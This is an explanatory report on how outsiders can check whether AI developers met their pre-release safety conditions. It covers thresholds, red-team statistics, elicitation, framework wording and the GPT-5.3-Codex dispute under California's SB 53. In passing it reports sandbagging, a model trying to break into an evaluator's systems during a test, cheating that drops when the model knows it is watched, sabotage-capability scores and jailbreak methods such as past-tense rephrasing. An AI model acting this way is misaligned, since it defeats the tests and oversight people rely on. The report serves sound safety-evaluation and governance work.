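# Verifying that a developer's pre-release safety conditions for a frontier AI model have been met

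## What a pre-release safety condition is and what it takes to check one

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish conditions that a model must meet before release. Most of these conditions have an if-then form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. The developer holds the model back until the protection works. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. The "then" half usually has two parts. Refusals and monitoring stop users from getting the dangerous help, and security prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Strong refusals with weak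 security would not meet the condition, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals.

A developer publishes its thresholds, and the safeguards that go with each, in a document called a safety framework. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. UK officials asked developers about such policies ahead of the AI safety summit in November 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written when the idea was less than a year old, lists only those two companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

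### Three checks and their evidence

Whether a developer has met its condition depends on three facts, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: whether the model reached the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether the developer followed its own framework.

The ideal evidence for the threshold check would come from giving determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, telling them to make and release a weapon, and comparing them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but the Carnegie Endowment describes three alternatives. Testers can run laboratory trials in which volunteers work on a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. They can have a human expert play a future model over a chat line, then draw test questions from the transcripts. Or they can quiz the model on biology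 and chemistry, which was the most common method in 2024 because it is quick and cheap. The quiz is designed to be easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it is probably far from the threshold. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because the model may have memorised similar questions, and answering questions is very different from coaching a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

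To check the safeguards, a "red team" attacks the protected model by trying to get forbidden help from it, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails. The team most wants to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works across many forbidden requests. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its safety tests and protections. Some also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

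Neither tests nor attacks can show whether the company kept to its own rules. That takes internal records. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the material for a procedure check into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and public statements
- procedural, such as internal reports and system documentation
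- operational, such as interviews with staff
- technical, such as codebases and monitoring systems

In interviews, employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, or they may bring up problems that they never raised with their managers. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish between reviewing compliance (whether the company follows its framework) and reviewing adequacy (whether the framework and its implementation reduce the risk enough). A company can pass one review and fail the other, since it might follow a weak framework exactly, or build excellent safeguards but skip a promised sign-off. Outside reviews of compliance were still scarce in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They attributed this partly to how new most frameworks were, and partly to the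 lack of public information and of any standard external audit.

### Why "not crossed" is the harder claim

A test can show that a model is able to write a working attack on a piece of software, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed under other conditions, such as with different prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound.

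Their main example is old but still among the best. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A developer that had stopped at the 5% result could have reported in good faith that its model was poor at exploiting these flaws.

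The change was in elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. It covers prompts, tools, scaffolding, repeated tries and sometimes further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about a test set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, since someone with more computing power or a better harness may get more out of the model. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

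Further training is the strongest of these methods, and it can expose abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments with "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the locked ability. This matters because models can also underperform on tests strategically, which is called sandbagging. But the method needs demonstrations, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply them for a skill no human has.

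When the concern is misuse by people, the threshold is about what an attacker could get from the model. Testers therefore need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, but they don't need to find everything. Developers can give testers an advantage by providing versions of the model without safety training or by letting them train it further. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret, and it is doubtful against a well-funded state. It doesn't help when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found.

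Developers have adjusted to this difficulty. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) described "inability" arguments, the claim that a model is not capable of catastrophic harm, as the core of the safety cases made up to then. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible when tests give only a lower bound on capability. But a developer that treats the threshold as crossed must now show that its safeguards hold, which requires proving another negative, that no attack gets through.

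Positive results need checking too, because a model can pass a test by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute watches for this in its capability tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that staff had misconfigured so that no model could solve it. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had got in and taken the answer, a tester looking only at the score would have credited it with the skill the test was meant to measure, when it had actually shown a different skill that is also worrying.

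### What a clean record supports

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts on a model and every one fails. If the safeguard's true failure rate is f, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the clean run leaves plausible:

f ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With 300 clean trials, the strongest claim the team can support is that the failure rate is under 1%. To support a claim of under one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean trials.

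An attacker's sum runs the other way. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1% and k at 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A safeguard with that failure rate would get through a 300-trial test with no failures about 74% of the time, so the test would probably miss a weakness that gives an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts better than even odds. The table combines the two formulas, using the highest failure rate that each failure-free test does not rule out.

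| Clean trials | Failure rate below about | Chance that 1,000 attempts succeed at least once, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The last column matters most where an attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system knows at once which of 1,000 attempts worked, but a novice with 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, may gain little because they cannot tell which one it is.

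### Where the arithmetic misleads

Both formulas assume independent trials with a fixed chance of success, and real attackers break that assumption. They read the refusals, work out what triggered them and try something else. Once they have a universal jailbreak, the chance of success per attempt can jump from one in a thousand to nearly one on every forbidden request the method covers. The formulas can also overstate the risk, because a filter that blocks a request once will tend to block it again, and a company that monitors its users can close an account long before the thousandth try.

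For this reason, some testers measure the effort needed to bypass safeguards instead of counting failures. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Hours of expert work are a less misleading measure than a refusal rate, but they depend on the experts. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's findings can change with its membership, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools, and they warn against reading "no risk found" as "low risk".

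The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of request that the testers sent. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to defeat some models' safety training, and a test set without such rephrasings would not show how a model responds to them. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from June 2026, lists gaps in coverage and unrepresentative prompts among the reasons why results before release may correlate poorly with behaviour after it. OpenAI met this problem with a model built for long-running tasks. It paused internal use of the model after a series of incidents, then turned the observed failures into new tests, reasoning that a test should match the length and mix of the work the model will do.

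The remaining reason on OpenAI's list is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The system card reports these figures, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

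It is not obvious how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result fits the common fear that models behave better when they know someone is watching, but it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

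Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving the correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and giving a wrong one shifted them substantially in the other. The two findings may be compatible, since the line in the Fable experiment revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. Both findings concern how models choose to behave, and it is an open question how far they apply to tests of dangerous ability or of safeguards. But if the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

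OpenAI's proposed remedy is to start from de-identified conversations that users had with a recent model and simulate how the new one would behave in its place. The result should look less like a test because most of it is real conversation. Outsiders can seldom repeat the exercise because user conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour often relies on data that only its developer holds. One way round this is to let outsiders work inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organisation Transluce on 13 November 2026, describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review its internal alignment tests.

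## How developers write their conditions, and how testable the wording is

A test can show that a developer met its condition only if the wording makes clear what meeting it involves. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exact on some points and very loose on others, and all three companies keep revising them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 26 May, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its framework would come to cover training as well as release. Six weeks later, it was still working on a text to codify its new training practices, according to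 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area of danger, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in version 3.1 it added lower ones in some areas for harm that is significant but not severe.

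| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological trigger | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | Known weapons (version 2.2): significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. New weapons (version 3.3): can stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
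| Cyber trigger | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own | Lists cyber operations as a covered threat (version 2.2) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research trigger | High: worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Doubles the pace at which AI capabilities advanced in 2018–2024 | Has made AI progress substantially faster, or can fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |
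| Required | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release (for AI research, security only). Critical: safeguards during development too | Published reports that quantify the risk from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals | A safety case before outside release, and a recommended level of security |
| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, can request outside review of the risk reports | An "appropriate governance function" |
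| What stops | High: release. Critical: further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Anthropic is free to pause even where its policy does not require it | Outside release, until the remaining risk is acceptable; for AI research, high-risk internal use as well |

Some of these triggers can be confirmed only after the fact. Google DeepMind's first AI research threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, so nobody can tell that a model has crossed it until the acceleration has happened. OpenAI's "several months" criterion has the same problem, which is presumably why OpenAI pairs it with an earlier sign, the superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind addresses the problem by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the actual ones.

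Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to doubling the rate of progress, which could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers. Productivity would probably double much earlier, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same computers. Version 3.1 specified that the phrase refers to the advance in capabilities.

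At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The CEO or a delegate appoints the committee's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the committee. Google DeepMind does not name the body that decides. A commentary called *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the new governance section as thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment.

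Meta and xAI differ much more, at least in the texts METR compared in December 2025. Meta starts from scenarios, such as small groups with little skill carrying out complex laboratory protocols, and considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta stops development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, although it says it "may utilize" them. METR found a condition for halting release in xAI's framework, but none for halting development. Of the twelve frameworks, nine had a condition for halting release and eight had one for halting development.

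### Why one company's "High" is not another's

Developers use the word "critical" differently. If a model enabled an untrained person to build a known biological weapon, OpenAI would rate it High, because it reserves Critical for new threats and full automation. Microsoft would rate the same model Critical, because its top level, as METR quotes it, includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person. Google DeepMind uses "critical" in the name of every main threshold.

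The standards of comparison for AI research differ even more. OpenAI compares a model with help for its own researchers, and Google DeepMind compares it with the work of Google's own teams, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company but not the other because their staff work differently. A threefold speedup in AI progress would pass Anthropic's twofold threshold but probably fall short of OpenAI's fivefold one, though OpenAI might still classify the model as Critical based on its other indicator.

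Ratings also depend on how thoroughly each company tested and what it does when the tests are inconclusive. Some developers treat a threshold as crossed when they can't rule it out, so a "High" rating may mean that a model gives dangerous help, or only that the developer couldn't show that it doesn't.

A single company can have two sets of definitions. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and it notes there that its separate Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

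This weakens one of the original purposes of thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had hoped that a crossed threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act as well. Persuading them is harder when other developers have set different thresholds.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, word by word

A model with tools reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits, covering "all severity levels", against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and to do so "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

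OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or list the systems to count from. Six might be many if they include the main web browsers and operating systems, or very few compared with the thousands that run hospitals and power grids.

**Hardened.** Owners can harden a system to different degrees by patching it, removing features they don't need and adding defences. Part of the difference between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds is that High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical to "hardened" ones. OpenAI provides no way to tell which kind a tester has chosen.

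On a strict reading, "**without human intervention**" means that nobody may do anything after someone starts the model, so a tester who restarts a crashed run has intervened. A looser reading would let people choose the target, fix the equipment and confirm that the exploit works, as long as the model does the hacking.

The word "can" is also open to interpretation. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts, at great expense, can do the task in one sense, and that might be enough for a well-funded attacker.

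OpenAI first declared that a model had met this threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the finding in plainer words, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than the original, because a model that needed a person's guidance at every third step would still meet it, despite the human intervention. The paraphrase also leaves out "all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be critical. It is a summary for general readers, and OpenAI's reviewers may have used a stricter test. A looser reading of a danger threshold leads to more caution, because more models cross it. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could use the strict reading to argue that a similar model fell short.

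A testable version is not hard to write. It might set the threshold at working exploits for at least 10 of 20 named, fully patched systems, each produced within three days and with no human input after the first instruction. Anyone with the model and the list could check that. But a model that broke into nine of the systems would stay below the threshold, even if one of them was the software that runs a power grid. The list would also go out of date as the systems' makers fixed the flaws testers found.

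OpenAI's commitment for models that reach the Critical level is also loosely worded. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read alone, this means the halt ends once OpenAI has written the requirements down. Elsewhere, the framework says that the safeguards must also reduce the risk during development. In 2025, however, OpenAI had no Critical standard to publish, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

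### What would falsify "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" alone would mean making the risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows a larger risk. OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable. If an analyst showed that a model's safeguards left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe attack each year, or even 1 in 100, this would not contradict OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

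A successful jailbreak would not refute the claim either. OpenAI can argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. If a jailbreak disproves the first argument, OpenAI can still rely on the second. Layering defences is reasonable because none is perfect, but it means that hardly any single observation could show that the safeguards as a whole had failed.

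For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", which is the closest it comes to a pass mark. A safeguard would fail OpenAI's own standard if a red team got through more often than the threshold allowed. But OpenAI does not promise to publish these thresholds, and it reserves the right to summarise or redact what it discloses about safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, advertised "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimisation means in practice. The framework's appendix lists possible tests, such as how often attackers succeed for a given amount of resources, but with a warning that the list is not a definitive checklist.

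OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders could falsify a claim that the group was confident if they had the records, since minutes might show that its members had doubts or never discussed the matter. This would check the procedure rather than the safeguards, and it is not a very strong check, because the CEO may accept whatever risk remains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

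Google DeepMind's standard for safeguards is close to circular. The company will consider them adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", which it does not define. For security, it recommends more definite, numbered levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The level for biological and cyber threats is "2+", meaning RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But a model can pass without meeting the recommended level if Google DeepMind "otherwise" judges its security adequate, or decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

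### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They want a company to first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards, leave a margin for error, and show why meeting the standard keeps the risk under the limit. Such a framework would specify how much risk is acceptable, which "sufficiently minimize" leaves open.

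One assessment of twelve companies used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score highest on governance, at 75%, and lowest on analysing risk, at 39%. The analysis group includes the limits on risk and the measurable standards that put them into practice, so even combining the best clauses from all twelve frameworks would leave most of the problem of analysing risk unsolved.

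Governance should be easier to fix, because companies can copy practices from older industries. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. In their scoring, only Anthropic's framework described that role in detail.

These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that the scoring was subjective. They scored the 2025 texts, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1.

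### Precise or flexible?

Developers have good reasons for keeping their wording flexible. Threats and tests change quickly, and Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always tell in advance which ones will be appropriate. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on similar grounds. A fixed score can also become misleading as elicitation improves, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

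Anthropic tried more exact wording in its first policy, and in October 2024 it published a review of its compliance. Its latest evaluations were three days later than the three-month interval allowed. Some did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one area the tests were not designed to establish a promised safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the three extra days had allowed better testing. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible, and it extended the interval to six months.

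This episode offers evidence for both sides. The three-day delay is unlikely to have made anyone less safe, and the sixfold buffer required measuring something that nobody knew how to measure. But the deadline was exact enough that anyone with the dates could see Anthropic had missed it. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is too vague for anyone to detect a lapse that small.

The main objection to flexible wording is that a company can always declare a vague condition met, and it has to interpret the wording just when it wants to release the model. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often qualify the most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at letting outsiders hold it to account.

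Vague wording is a bigger problem in the safeguards a condition requires than in the threshold that triggers them. When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can act as if it had. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When a company can't tell whether its safeguards are sufficient, its only precautions are to strengthen them or hold the model back.

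Flexibility also lets a company move the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to be about help for moderately resourced teams of experts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that version 3.3 of the policy instead describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic presents this as a clarification that better fits the threat it has in mind. It may be, but a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its best members could plausibly cross the old threshold and not the new one.

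A company could keep its framework general and still commit to exact pass marks for each model before testing starts. OpenAI partly does this already by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated capability tests in advance. If it published those thresholds and its efficacy thresholds before it had the results, or deposited them with an outside body, other people could tell whether a model had passed or the company had changed the pass mark. OpenAI could still overrule a result it thought misleading, but it would have to explain why. Attackers would learn little from the pass marks as long as the test questions stayed secret.

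## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law on keeping to a published framework

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law lets each company write its own conditions. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The dispute was about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

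### What the law requires

SB 53 is narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It puts into effect the recommendations of a working group he convened. A California State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers accountable.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act applies its stricter requirements from 10^25 operations. Most of the California law's duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

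The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. These thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

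| What a large developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed every year; any material change published within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model | No later than its release | The public |
| A summary of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
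| A report of any "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or for imminent danger an appropriate authority such as the police |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

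The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act does not explain how to count violations, so it's unclear whether a safeguard missing for 60 days counts as one violation or 60.

The act also protects whistleblowers, in particular employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These provisions could matter a great deal for checking whether a developer followed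 its procedures, because the staff who do this work are often the only people who know whether a promised safeguard exists.

### What became checkable, and what did not

Before SB 53, a company that skipped a promised safeguard risked bad publicity. Now the attorney general can ask a court to judge whether the company's conduct matched its published framework. A company can violate the act by failing to follow its framework or by making a materially misleading statement about having followed it. The act makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failures to follow the framework. A developer that honestly misread its own rules could therefore still be liable, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

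The developer still decides what its framework says. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but the act sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the state can review compliance but not adequacy. That is a serious limit if the framework commits the developer to very little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of OpenAI's framework.

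A developer can also rewrite its framework. It has to publish a justification, but the act does not require the new version to be as strong as the old one. The act also does not give any agency the right to test a model, and it does not require developers to let outsiders test one. A developer that used no outside evaluators would meet the reporting duty by disclosing that it had used none.

### The disputed row

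OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It was also the first to pass all three of the company's test sets, which cover professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It solved 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI considers high scores on all three sets necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the rating as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

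The Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds has one column for the risk that a capability creates and another for the safeguards it calls for. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protections against a model that deceives or works against its developer while the company's own staff are using it. Only the risk column mentions how independently the model can work. It describes models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and other technical restraints "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines that capability as being able to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, with no human directing it.

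Fortune reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

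OpenAI monitors how its staff use the model, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require. But it argued that the requirement did not apply. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

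### Which reading is better?

The plain wording favours the Midas Project, because the line that states the requirement has no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* read the text the same way but with less certainty. It listed misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers, but added the word "probably".

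The layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The heading of the safeguards column describes them as "risk-specific". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, and this risk arises only when the model is autonomous, a model without autonomy would not need the safeguard for it.

Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a misalignment report if a model has High capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories". This sentence is part of an entry on long-range autonomy, so it makes more sense as a rule only for models that have long-range autonomy. If it applied to all models, it would have covered every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, and the line in the cybersecurity row would be redundant.

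Another passage in the framework is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists the arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". A lack of autonomy is therefore something to argue with evidence in a safeguards report, rather than a reason to skip the report. Skipping it may have made little difference in practice, since a spokesperson told Fortune that the company's Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. But a written report would have recorded the evidence, and the attorney general could have asked for it.

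The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. SB 53 makes this easy, since OpenAI could have amended the wording and published its reasons within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI put a note in the system card and promised clearer wording in future versions.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on a claim about the model's long-range autonomy that it could not test well. The company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

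The best evidence for OpenAI's position came from the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of the challenges. Other results in the same system card are less reassuring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks, and OpenAI itself took the network results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

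Apollo Research, an outside tester, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model lacking a capability, and OpenAI was making that kind of argument about autonomy. However, the tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage.

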